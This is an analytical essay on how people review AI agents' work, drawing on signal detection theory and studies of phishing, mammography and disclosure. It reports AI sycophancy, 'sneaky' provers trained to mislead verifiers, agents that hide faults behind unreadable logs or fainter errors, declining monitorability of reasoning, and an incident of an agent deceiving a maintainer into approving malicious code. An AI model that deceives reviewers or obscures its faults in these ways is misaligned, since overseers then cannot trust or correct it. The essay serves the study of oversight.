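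Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that products trained on users' feedback have done so in practice. In a well-known case, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in people's preferences can pass into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. Because sycophancy depends on the reader, the same reply could look sound to the user who prompted it and obviously wrong to an outside reviewer.

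### Training for solutions that people can check

Rewarding correctness doesn't solve the whole problem, because a correct solution can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to solve grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

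Kirchner and colleagues then tried what they call checkability training, in which a large model (the "prover") writes solutions for a much smaller model (the "verifier") to judge. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds, so it learns from the wrong solutions that convinced earlier verifiers. They then train the prover against the new verifier.

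The method aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those a comparable model wrote to deceive it. In signal detection terms, perfect completeness and soundness would leave no overlap between the distributions for correct and wrong solutions. Training only to convince can instead shift both distributions towards acceptance.

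In the main human experiment, 75 judges made 15,983 judgements. Each judge saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from the untrained model, even though the prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

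The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. Judges became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds, and the errors became subtler. Early solutions contained many obvious mistakes, whereas a later one miscalculated the number of gallons in an otherwise orderly answer. But the drop in accuracy was measured in a pilot study of ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the result.

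The same pilot included a model that was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the model was right. This training is closer to ordinary RLHF, and the judges' accuracy with this model didn't change significantly between rounds. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' result, because the pilot was small and flawed, the tasks differed, and an argument that fools a small model may not fool a person.

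Checkability training also depends on conditions that many review tasks don't meet. Developers need problems with known answers and a verifier that is neither too weak nor too similar to the prover. Grade-school maths has clear answers and familiar steps. A reader can check a line of arithmetic in seconds, but may need hours to check one claim in a report about a security flaw.

### When explanations help people reject wrong advice

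An explanation can make it easier for a reviewer to accept good advice or to reject bad advice. Studies often report only overall accuracy, which combines the two effects. For example, an analyst who is right 70% of the time alone would reach 90% by accepting all the advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time, without rejecting any of the wrong advice.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft's own AI agent for sorting emails that users had reported as phishing (attempts to steal information through false messages). Analysts with the agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% compared with a control group, and found up to 6.5 times as many real phishing emails per minute. Bono names the agent's explanations and its ordering of the queue as significant reasons for the efficiency gain. This is good evidence that explanations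 can be useful at work, but the overall gain doesn't show how often analysts rejected the agent's wrong verdicts.

The maths experiment supports this more directly. Right and wrong solutions were equally common, so people couldn't have improved merely by accepting more of them. The clearer solutions helped because people could check them in the time available.

Research suggests that debate can also help. Two people or AI models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. If both arguments are equally persuasive, their slants cancel out, and any remaining advantage can come from the evidence. Kirchner and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues trained models to be persuasive without telling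 them the right answers, and found that the models' debates could help non-expert judges.

Debate doesn't always help, though. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people didn't improve the accuracy of judges with limited time. The studies in which debate helped also relied mainly on questions about stories, with verified quotations from the text, so judges could trust that a quotation was real and only had to decide what it meant. Wen and colleagues' judges had no such guarantee, and some accepted wrong answers because of evidence the model had made up.

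The effort of checking seems to explain much of the difference between these results. An explanation helps people reject wrong advice if it points to something they can check with less effort than doing the whole task. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, people are more likely to judge it by how it sounds.

Advice can worsen the judgement of even skilled reviewers. The Transmitter describes a comparison in which 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with the tool than without it, so the tool seems to have led them away from correct findings.

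### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested how far an AI agent influences expert decisions that have no single right answer. Fifty specialists in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it.

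The analysis involved four choices before the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in levels | Comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
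| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Extend |

In KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each case, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

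On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have matched its randomly assigned option 50% of the time. Reversing the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%. If we place each analyst's leaning on a line with a cut-off between the options, this change corresponds to a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations. That figure pools many people and decisions, so it is only a rough measure of the effect's size.

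Participants who had taken a side before hearing the agent's view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller estimated effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the preferences assigned for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds, a manager who examined only the final recommendation would miss most of the agent's influence, which came through earlier choices about what to measure and how.

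The trial measured deference under ambiguity. Both options were defensible, so none of these choices was a miss, and without faulty outputs there is no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′. We can't infer from it how often the same people would have accepted a wrong analysis, particularly as the agent had instructions to give way to clear contrary evidence. Deferring can also be sensible when either option will do and the agent has given a good reason for one.

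The result leaves open the same question as the last two rows of the first table, and Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know the answer. The agent's arguments may have persuaded participants by changing how they saw the evidence, or participants may have been willing to accept the agent's choice whatever they thought of it. When they justified their decisions afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but people may repeat a convenient argument without being convinced by it. Giving them a similar task later without the agent could help distinguish the two explanations, because people who had been persuaded should still prefer the same option.

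Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, since people can give reasons for a choice without saying where the reasons came from, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. But their explanations would have given an outside reader little sign of how much the agent had contributed. The Transmitter describes a similar result with estate agents and students who valued properties after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

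The trial was fairly small, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The main effect is so large that neither the sample size nor the late registration is likely to explain it. The weaker results for the final recommendation deserve more caution.

凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without the AI agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. An organisation that removed the agent to protect its analysts' independence might therefore get more independent work, but with many more mistakes.

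The influence matters more when many people use the same model. Two analysts who each choose between two options at random agree half the time. If both follow the same model's preference 86% of the time, they agree about 76% of the time, and their chance of agreeing on all four decisions rises from 6% to about 33%. A reader who took their agreement as independent confirmation would be too confident. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this false consensus, including in AI safety research.

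Reviewers of AI outputs face similar ambiguity when they decide whether a deletion was within the scope of a task or whether a summary was fair. Even if the agent explains its choice honestly, the reviewer may hear only the case for that choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both options or ask for the user's view first. Turner advises analysts to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives.

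## When an agent gains from being hard to read

Signal detection theory assumes that the source of the evidence has no stake in the verdict. Photon noise in a CT scan is the same whether or not the radiologist finds the tumour. An AI agent may have a stake, either because training rewarded it for getting approval or because it needs approval to finish its task. It also writes much of the evidence the reviewer sees.

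Whether such an agent gains from writing unclearly depends on what reviewers do when they can't tell whether an output is faulty. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with ten faults, an ideal reviewer accepted by default when a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm. In that case, lowering d′ from 2 to 1 cut the share of faulty outputs flagged from 44% to 4%, so an agent with a fault to hide would gain a lot from writing unclearly.

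When a miss was 300 times as bad as a false alarm, the default was to flag. The same loss of clarity barely changed the share of faulty outputs flagged, from 94% to 95%, so the agent would gain nothing. But false alarms on sound work rose from 33% to 73%. Flagging by default removes the reward for unclear writing, but it leaves people who need the sound work worse off.

These figures assume that the reviewer knows how poor the evidence is. A reviewer who accepts by default might instead miss the change and keep the old cut-off. If irrelevant detail doubles the noise, that reviewer flags 47% of faulty outputs and 14% of sound ones, so the agent gains nothing unless the reviewer gives up before reaching the fault. If the fault becomes half as conspicuous and the noise stays the same, the reviewer flags only 13% of faulty outputs, so making the fault fainter protects the agent better than making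 the record noisier.

### Unclear writing as a clue

A reviewer who can't read an output can still treat its unreadability as evidence. Suppose that 30% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones are unreadable. Faulty outputs are then six times as likely as sound ones to be unreadable. If the reviewer first put the chance of a fault at 1%, an unreadable output raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 6 to 99, or about 6%. A readable output lowers the chance to about 0.7%.

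This is not always enough to justify a flag. If ten of 1,000 outputs are faulty, about three faulty outputs and 50 sound ones would be unreadable. Flagging all the unreadable outputs is better than accepting them all only if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

The same rates can arise without any agent hiding anything. Suppose 40% of outputs on hard tasks and 2% on easy tasks are unreadable, whether or not the work is sound. If 74% of faulty outputs and 8% of sound ones come from hard tasks, the overall rates of unreadable outputs are again 30% and 5%. A reviewer who doesn't know how hard the task was should still raise the estimated chance of a fault to 6% when the output is unreadable. But a reviewer who knows the task was hard should already put that chance at 8.5%, and unreadable text shouldn't change it.

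The clue can also become less useful once reviewers act on it. If they flag everything unreadable, an agent that wrote unclearly to get approval has to write clearly or hide the fault some other way. The 30% would then fall, and a reviewer who kept using the old figure would be too suspicious of unreadable work and too trusting of the rest.

### Why sceptical readers should get clear reports

Around 1980 several economists, including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, worked out when people gain by withholding information. In a simple example, sellers have goods with a quality from 1 to 10, and each can show the number or stay silent but can't lie. If buyers assume that silent sellers are average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or more does better by showing it. The silent sellers now range from 1 to 5 and average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 also gain by showing theirs. This process, which economists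 call unravelling, continues until only the sellers with a 1 have no reason to show their number.

If reviewers assumed the worst about unclear work, every agent with sound work would have a reason to write clearly, provided that agents know whether their work is sound, can't lie about it and can show it without effort. But an agent may miss its own mistakes, its report can be false, and some sound work is hard to explain.

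People also have to be sceptical enough of silence, and often they aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the argument with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. The theory predicts that senders will disclose all but the lowest numbers, but in the game they disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU column on disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

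A second experiment is closer to the situation of someone reading an agent's log. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, required senders to report a secret whole number from 1 to 10 truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. The simplest report was the number itself, and the most complicated was a list of 20 numbers that added up to it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high. After each round, both learned the true number, the report's complexity and the receiver's guess.

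Senders used more than five numbers in over half of their reports. As the rounds went on, they increasingly chose simple reports when the secret number was 8 or more and very long ones (at least 15 numbers) when it was 3 or less. When it was in between, they still used very long reports about a third of the time. This helped senders because receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low or in the middle. Senders kept using long reports despite the feedback, although in comparable games where senders can stay silent, repeated feedback eventually leads them to disclose nearly everything.

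Two explanations fit the guesses equally well. Receivers may not have realised that senders used long reports to hide low numbers, or they may have overrated their own arithmetic. When Jin and colleagues asked them, their answers suggested that they knew long reports usually meant low numbers but trusted their own sums too much. The journal version of *Complex Disclosure* leaves both explanations open.

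In an invented example, a receiver knows that long reports usually hide a number around 3, but adds up the list in one and gets 6. If the errors in the receiver's sums vary as much as the hidden numbers do, the best guess is 4.5, halfway between the two. An overconfident receiver who believes their errors are typically half as large as they really are will guess 5.4. Similarly, a developer may know that long logs can hide problems and still trust their own reading of one too much.

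The experiment was easier for readers than AI review in one respect, because every report contained the whole truth and a careful receiver could always recover it, whereas an agent's log may omit the fault. But participants had to do sums and had no other evidence, while a developer can often inspect the changed files.

### People as targets of deception

Phishing emails provide evidence on how well people judge messages designed to fool them. *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) combined two experiments with 250 people, who read a cartoon about phishing and then checked the inbox of a fictional office worker. Half of the 38 emails were phishing and the rest were legitimate. People judged 58% of the phishing emails and 76% of the legitimate ones correctly. They were poor at telling the two apart (d′ of about 0.9) and slightly reluctant to flag emails as phishing (c of about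 0.25).

They were also overconfident, like the receivers in the number game. Their average confidence was 85%, but only 67% of their answers were right. When they were 90% to 99% confident about a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time. The share of people who recognised a phishing email ranged from 15% to 85% depending on the email, but average confidence stayed between about 80% and 90% for every one, so people had little sense that the most deceptive emails were hard to judge.

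People were more careful about clicking links than about labelling emails. *Gone phishin'* (2016), a Carnegie Mellon University news release about an earlier analysis, reports that participants identified just over half of the phishing emails but left about three quarters of the phishing links unclicked. In the release, Casey Canfield, who led the research, says that some people caught nearly all of the phishing emails only because they suspected everything. Canfield also thinks that common training may make people more cautious without making them better at telling phishing from legitimate emails, and that the caution may be more useful. A later cost-benefit model by Canfield and Fischhoff, in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, likewise showed a greater net benefit from changing people's response bias than from improving their sensitivity.

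That advice works only while deceptive messages look more suspicious than honest ones. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) suggests that this may no longer hold for targeted messages written by AI. On average, its participants rated older real-world phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails, but rated the AI-written ones 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless emails. If the whole distribution of suspicion ratings is lower for faulty work than for sound work, a reviewer flags a larger share of the sound work at any cut-off, and more caution mostly penalises people whose work is sound.

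Behavioural evidence suggests the same conclusion, though less precisely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (Heiding, 2026) reports that 12% of people clicked a link in ordinary control emails, compared with 54% both for emails that human experts wrote and for emails that AI produced without help. Clicks on phishing emails give only the miss rate, so they can't distinguish lower sensitivity from a higher cut-off.

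One problem is that people rely on features a deceiver can remove. In the experiment behind *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), each extra suspicious feature, such as an urgent request, cut the odds of a correct judgement by about 32% for legitimate emails and raised them by about 46% for phishing emails. In both cases, each feature raised the odds of a "phishing" verdict by nearly half. An honest but clumsy sender can therefore attract more suspicion than a phisher who leaves these features out.

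A message's request is harder to disguise than its appearance. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) often distrusted a request to check a password or send a document even when the email looked professional. They also noticed when a request should have come by phone or through an internal website. A reviewer can similarly judge an agent's command, and whether the task needs it, before reading the agent's description of it.

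These studies offer limited evidence about reviewing agents, partly because none of the participants was reviewing an agent's work. *Replication*, a separate analysis by Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), found that people's scores on the phishing test didn't predict whether their home computers had malicious software. The 2019 analysis did find that people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files, but only nine people had no such files. Half of the test emails were phishing, compared with less than 1% of real email. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so they may also miss a larger share of phishing emails in ordinary inboxes.

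### Intent, training and difficulty

A reviewer looking at an unclear log usually can't tell why it is unclear. The agent may have made it unclear to get approval, training may have made the model's writing less informative without any aim of getting approval, or the work may be difficult to explain. Researchers who study company reports face the same uncertainty. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* describes how managers sometimes make reports complicated to include more precise detail and sometimes to stop investors understanding them.

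Some invalid reasoning certainly comes from the difficulty of the problem. Models write it more often on harder problems, even when they have nothing to gain from confusing anyone.

There is also good evidence that training can make reasoning less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a review of what developers have disclosed, warns that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning can teach the model to leave out the content and keep the behaviour. Pressure on the outputs alone may have a similar effect. Bakker and Anwar cite a 2026 paper by Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues whose title states that obfuscation learned this way "can generalise to unseen tasks". These effects can occur without the model intending to hide anything from a particular reviewer.

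Current models have become harder to monitor, but the developers' reports don't establish that this is deliberate. OpenAI reported a substantial decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra but did not call it deliberate concealment. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors but still "free of spontaneous obfuscation". Davies and Bearman also mention press reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If those reports are right, the network's design explains some of the missing text.

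An agent has used deliberate deception against a reviewer at least once outside a laboratory exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which an agent with internet access and some safeguards off invented identities to press a human maintainer to approve malicious code. The agent had no instructions to deceive, and the maintainer refused. An agent capable of this may still write most of its unclear logs for innocent reasons. A reviewer who treats every confusing log as deception will reject a lot of honest work on difficult problems.

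The effect of rejecting unclear work depends on why it is unclear. An agent that writes unclearly to win approval has a reason to stop once reviewers reject unclear work. If the lack of clarity is a habit from training, it will persist until developers retrain the model, whatever one reviewer decides. If the account is unclear because the task is hard, penalising it may encourage the agent to oversimplify, which leaves the reviewer with less evidence.

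The disclosure argument also applies to developers. Davies and Bearman want them to report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the model's raw reasoning and relevant details of its design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model computed
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much the reasoning adds to watching actions alone

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each left items out of their reports, though at least one of them has reported each item. If readers treated an omission as a sign of a bad result, developers with good results would have a reason to report them. Disclosure doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on a bad result, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. The reports also rely mainly on the developers' own tests, which outsiders can't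 easily repeat.

### Sending the work back

A reviewer who can't read an output can accept it, flag it, or return it and ask for a clearer account. The table gives the average loss from each choice for the earlier unreadable output, with a suspicion of 6% and no other evidence. Losses are in units of one false alarm and exclude any loss from the return itself.

| Cost of a miss | Accept now | Flag now | Return, rewrite gives d′ of 1 | Return, d′ of 2 | Return, d′ of 3 |
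|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 2.86 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

A reviewer should return the work when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the loss from asking. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best immediate choice is to flag the work, with an expected loss of 0.94 false alarms. A rewrite with a d′ of 2 lowers that to 0.48, so asking is worthwhile if it adds a loss of less than 0.46 false alarms. If a false alarm wastes an hour, the return can take up to about 28 minutes, including the second reading and any delay. A rewrite that only reaches a d′ of 1 saves a tenth of a false alarm, or about six minutes.

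Returning unclear work also reduces the agent's incentive to produce it. If the new account restores a d′ of 2, the agent gains nothing from having written the first one unclearly, and sound but unclear work is delayed instead of rejected. The reviewer would return about 53 of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them sound.

The danger is that a rewrite will read more smoothly without being more informative. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a stricter format for agents' reasoning, argues that a chain of thought is at best a plausible account after the fact, and that in the worst case models learn to satisfy the evaluator. Asking for a clearer account invites this. Suppose the reviewer takes the rewrite at face value and sets the cut-off for a d′ of 2, but the new wording has made faulty work look one standard deviation better than the reviewer supposes. If a miss counts as a loss of 50, the average loss is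 then 1.14, which is worse than flagging the unreadable version. If asking adds a loss of 0.1, such a reviewer should ask only if at least 45% of rewrites really clarify the work.

The reviewer can improve those odds by asking for something they can check without trusting the agent's account, such as a list of the files the agent changed or the output of a test that the reviewer can run again. An agent can easily satisfy "Please explain this better" with better prose. Keeping the first version also helps, because a worrying detail that disappears from the second is a reason to look at the files.

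Each time a reviewer sends faulty work back, the agent gets another chance to have it accepted. If the same fault stays in every version, and the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching it each time and accepts the first version that looks clean, the fault has a 49% chance of getting through within three versions. Each request may also reveal what the reviewer found suspicious, which makes it easier for the agent to tailor the next version. A reviewer who has asked once for something specific and received only a more polished explanation should usually flag the work or inspect it directly.

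## Second readers, automated checks and training

A reviewer can get a second judgement from another person or an automated checker instead of relying on the agent for a better account. How much this adds depends largely on whether the reviewer and the second judge make mistakes on the same outputs.

### What a second judgement can add

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1 and an automated checker has a d′ of 2. If their errors are independent and someone combines their degrees of suspicion optimally, the pair has a d′ of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the checker alone catches 64% of faulty outputs and the pair catches 72%.

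Shared errors reduce this gain. A confident but wrong explanation, for example, may reassure both the person and the checker. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best combined value is

d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

With a correlation of 0.25, the pair's d′ is 2.07. With a correlation of 0.5, it is exactly 2, the same as the checker's alone, so the reviewer adds nothing. Poor weighting can make the pair worse than the checker alone. If both opinions get equal weight, the pair's d′ is 2.12 when the errors are independent but only 1.73 when the correlation is 0.5.

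In practice, reviewers often give only a yes or no. Suppose two reviewers each flag 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, with independent errors. If one flag is enough to stop an output, they stop 96% of faulty outputs and 36% of sound ones. This gain comes from more than a greater readiness to flag, because a single reviewer who lowered the cut-off enough to catch 96% of faulty outputs would also stop 53% of sound ones. If both reviewers must flag an output to stop it, they stop 64% of faulty outputs and 4% of sound ones. Either rule raises d′ from 1.68 to 2.11, but c is −0.70 under the first rule and +0.70 under the second.

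Combining two checks often helps less in practice than in theory. In Anthropic's comparison of 1,053 testers with its auto mode, the testers' refusals would have stopped only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

### Prompts shown with the image

For decades, radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, as a second opinion. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, tested how such marks affect people when cancers are rare. Their participants were volunteers, not radiologists, and the researchers placed red boxes to stand in for the software's marks.

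In one experiment, 24 people searched 5,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained a cancer and another 2% a benign mass. A box surrounded the mass in 60% of those images, appeared elsewhere in 20%, and was absent from the rest. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box. The table compares their results with those of 24 other people who searched without boxes. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

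| | Cancers missed | False alarms on images without a mass |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20% | 13% |
| Aid, box on the cancer | 3% | |
| Aid, box in the wrong place | 24% | 47% |
| Aid, no box on this image | 16% | 32% |
| Aid, all images | 10% | 36% |

The aid halved the misses but nearly tripled the false alarms. Pooling each group gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of −0.5 with the aid, and a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of +0.1 without it. The boxes therefore made people flag more images without making them better at telling the images apart. The increase in false alarms was smaller in a further experiment with common masses, where the rate was 11% with a wrong box and 7% without one.

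Readers can miss more of the cancers that an aid fails to mark without trusting the aid blindly. In *Online Supplement 1*, which sets out the calculation for an ideal observer with an automated aid, the best cut-off depends on what the aid has just indicated. Suppose one output in 100 is faulty, a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a checker flags 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 misses 26% of faults when working alone. With the checker, that reviewer should miss only 2% of the faults it flags but 55% of those it doesn't. Total misses fall to 13%, and false alarms from 9% to 4%.

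This reasoning doesn't explain why people in Kunar and colleagues' study missed more cancers outside a misplaced box than on images without a box. Images without a box rarely contained a mass, so people had good reason to be stricter with them, but a misplaced box gave little information about the rest of the image. The box probably drew their attention away. When they noticed a cancer outside the box, they correctly called it cancerous only 60% of the time, compared with 72% for cancers inside it.

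### AI in breast screening

Newer software is much more accurate, and trials in real screening have had better results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%.

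Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) also counted cancers that doctors found between screening rounds. Screening with AI caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. Both groups had a correct-rejection rate of 98.5%. These rates give a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without. If the radiologists had reached 80.5% just by flagging more readily, their false-alarm rate would have risen from 1.5% to about 2.6%.

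This is good evidence that the arrangement as a whole raised sensitivity, but it doesn't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of giving the riskiest scans to two people. Some of the extra cancers may also have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Cancers found between screening rounds fell from 93 to 82, which shows that AI support was not worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

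### Advice after a first judgement

A reviewer who sees the advice only after making a judgement has at least looked at the evidence independently. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared different timings for the advice, again with volunteers and simulated prompts. Cancers appeared in 10% of the images.

In the first experiment, people either saw the prompts at once or could ask for them after giving an answer. When they had to ask, they did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the prompts appeared at once (32% versus 26%) but made fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%).

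In the second experiment, everyone gave a first answer before seeing the prompts and could then change it. People missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the prompts appeared from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The benefit came from images with the prompt in the wrong place. When the prompt was right, people missed more cancers if they saw it after their first answer (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change that answer.

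The timing didn't change d′ overall, but it lowered c. Kunar finds this puzzling, since a lower criterion should have produced more false alarms. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. If the 29% and 21% give equal weight to correct, wrong and absent prompts, weighting each type by how often it occurred changes the figures to about 20% and 17%.

Showing advice later may make people search less carefully beforehand because they expect the software to catch what they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the prompts appeared than when they had no software. In Kunar's experiment, people spent an average of 1.25 seconds on the first look and half a second on the second.

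A form of late advice is already in clinical use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 463,094 women in Germany. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Overall, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. This suggests better sensitivity, but the radiologists chose when to use the software, which also labelled many scans as normal in advance.

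### Separate judgements combined by a rule

The person and the AI can also judge without seeing each other's answers. Berger and colleagues tested one such rule, the "hybrid confirmation tree", in which an answer stands if the person and the AI agree on it. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

They applied the rule to judgements that people had already made in ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. In every dataset, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it used more human work than the method it was compared with. Nobody has yet shown in these datasets how people behave when they know they are breaking a tie.

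The gain came from how the two methods settle disagreements. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who received advice. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received advice rejected it 80% of the time.

With an AI error treated as the signal, the second person's d′ is 0.48, barely above the 0.43 for people with advice. But the criterion rises from −0.63 to +0.31, so the rule removed the advised people's readiness to reject the AI's answer. The rule improved accuracy mainly because it led to fewer rejections, and the AI was right 77% of the time.

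This result is mixed for anyone mainly concerned with catching an AI's mistakes. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 disagreements in which the AI was right and 13 in which it was wrong. The rule accepted about eight more right answers than advised people did, but also about four more wrong ones. Advice was the better method if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

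A formula shows when combining is more accurate. Let p be a person's accuracy without help and q the AI's accuracy. Let A be how often advised people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they are wrong, and R how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Subtracting the accuracy of advice from that of the rule in Berger and colleagues' model gives

(1 − p)q(p − A) + p(1 − q)(p − R)

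Combining does better when this is positive. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, the rates above give an advantage of 6.7 points. The real advantage was smaller, partly because the model is based on independent errors, and people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. Advice does better if people settle both kinds of disagreement correctly more often than an unaided person answers correctly.

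Combining also works badly when the people are much less accurate than the AI. In a test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The model predicts about 69% for the rule, so always accepting the AI's answer would have been far better. This was the only dataset in which some versions of AI advice with an explanation beat the rule.

How well the rule works also depends on who breaks the tie. When one of the more accurate people did, the rule beat advice by 17 points for the least accurate first judges and by 5.6 points for the most accurate. It did worse than advice when one of the least accurate people broke the tie. An organisation with few experts could therefore reserve them for disagreements.

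### How to set an automated checker

The best setting for an automated checker that works alone may be wrong for one that works with a person. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a signal detection analysis of people working with automatic alarms, found that optimising an alarm's own hits and false alarms will not get the best results from the person and alarm together.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with ten faults, where a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best c for a checker working alone with a d′ of 2 is 1.15, and at that setting it catches only 44% of the faults. If a person with a d′ of 2, whose errors are independent of the checker's, then examines only the flagged outputs, the pair's loss is equivalent to about 64 false alarms. Lowering the checker's c to 0 reduces that loss to about 51, because the person sees more of the faults and can dismiss most of the false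 alarms. However, the person then has to read about 165 outputs instead of 20, so the lower setting is worthwhile only if the extra reading takes little enough time.

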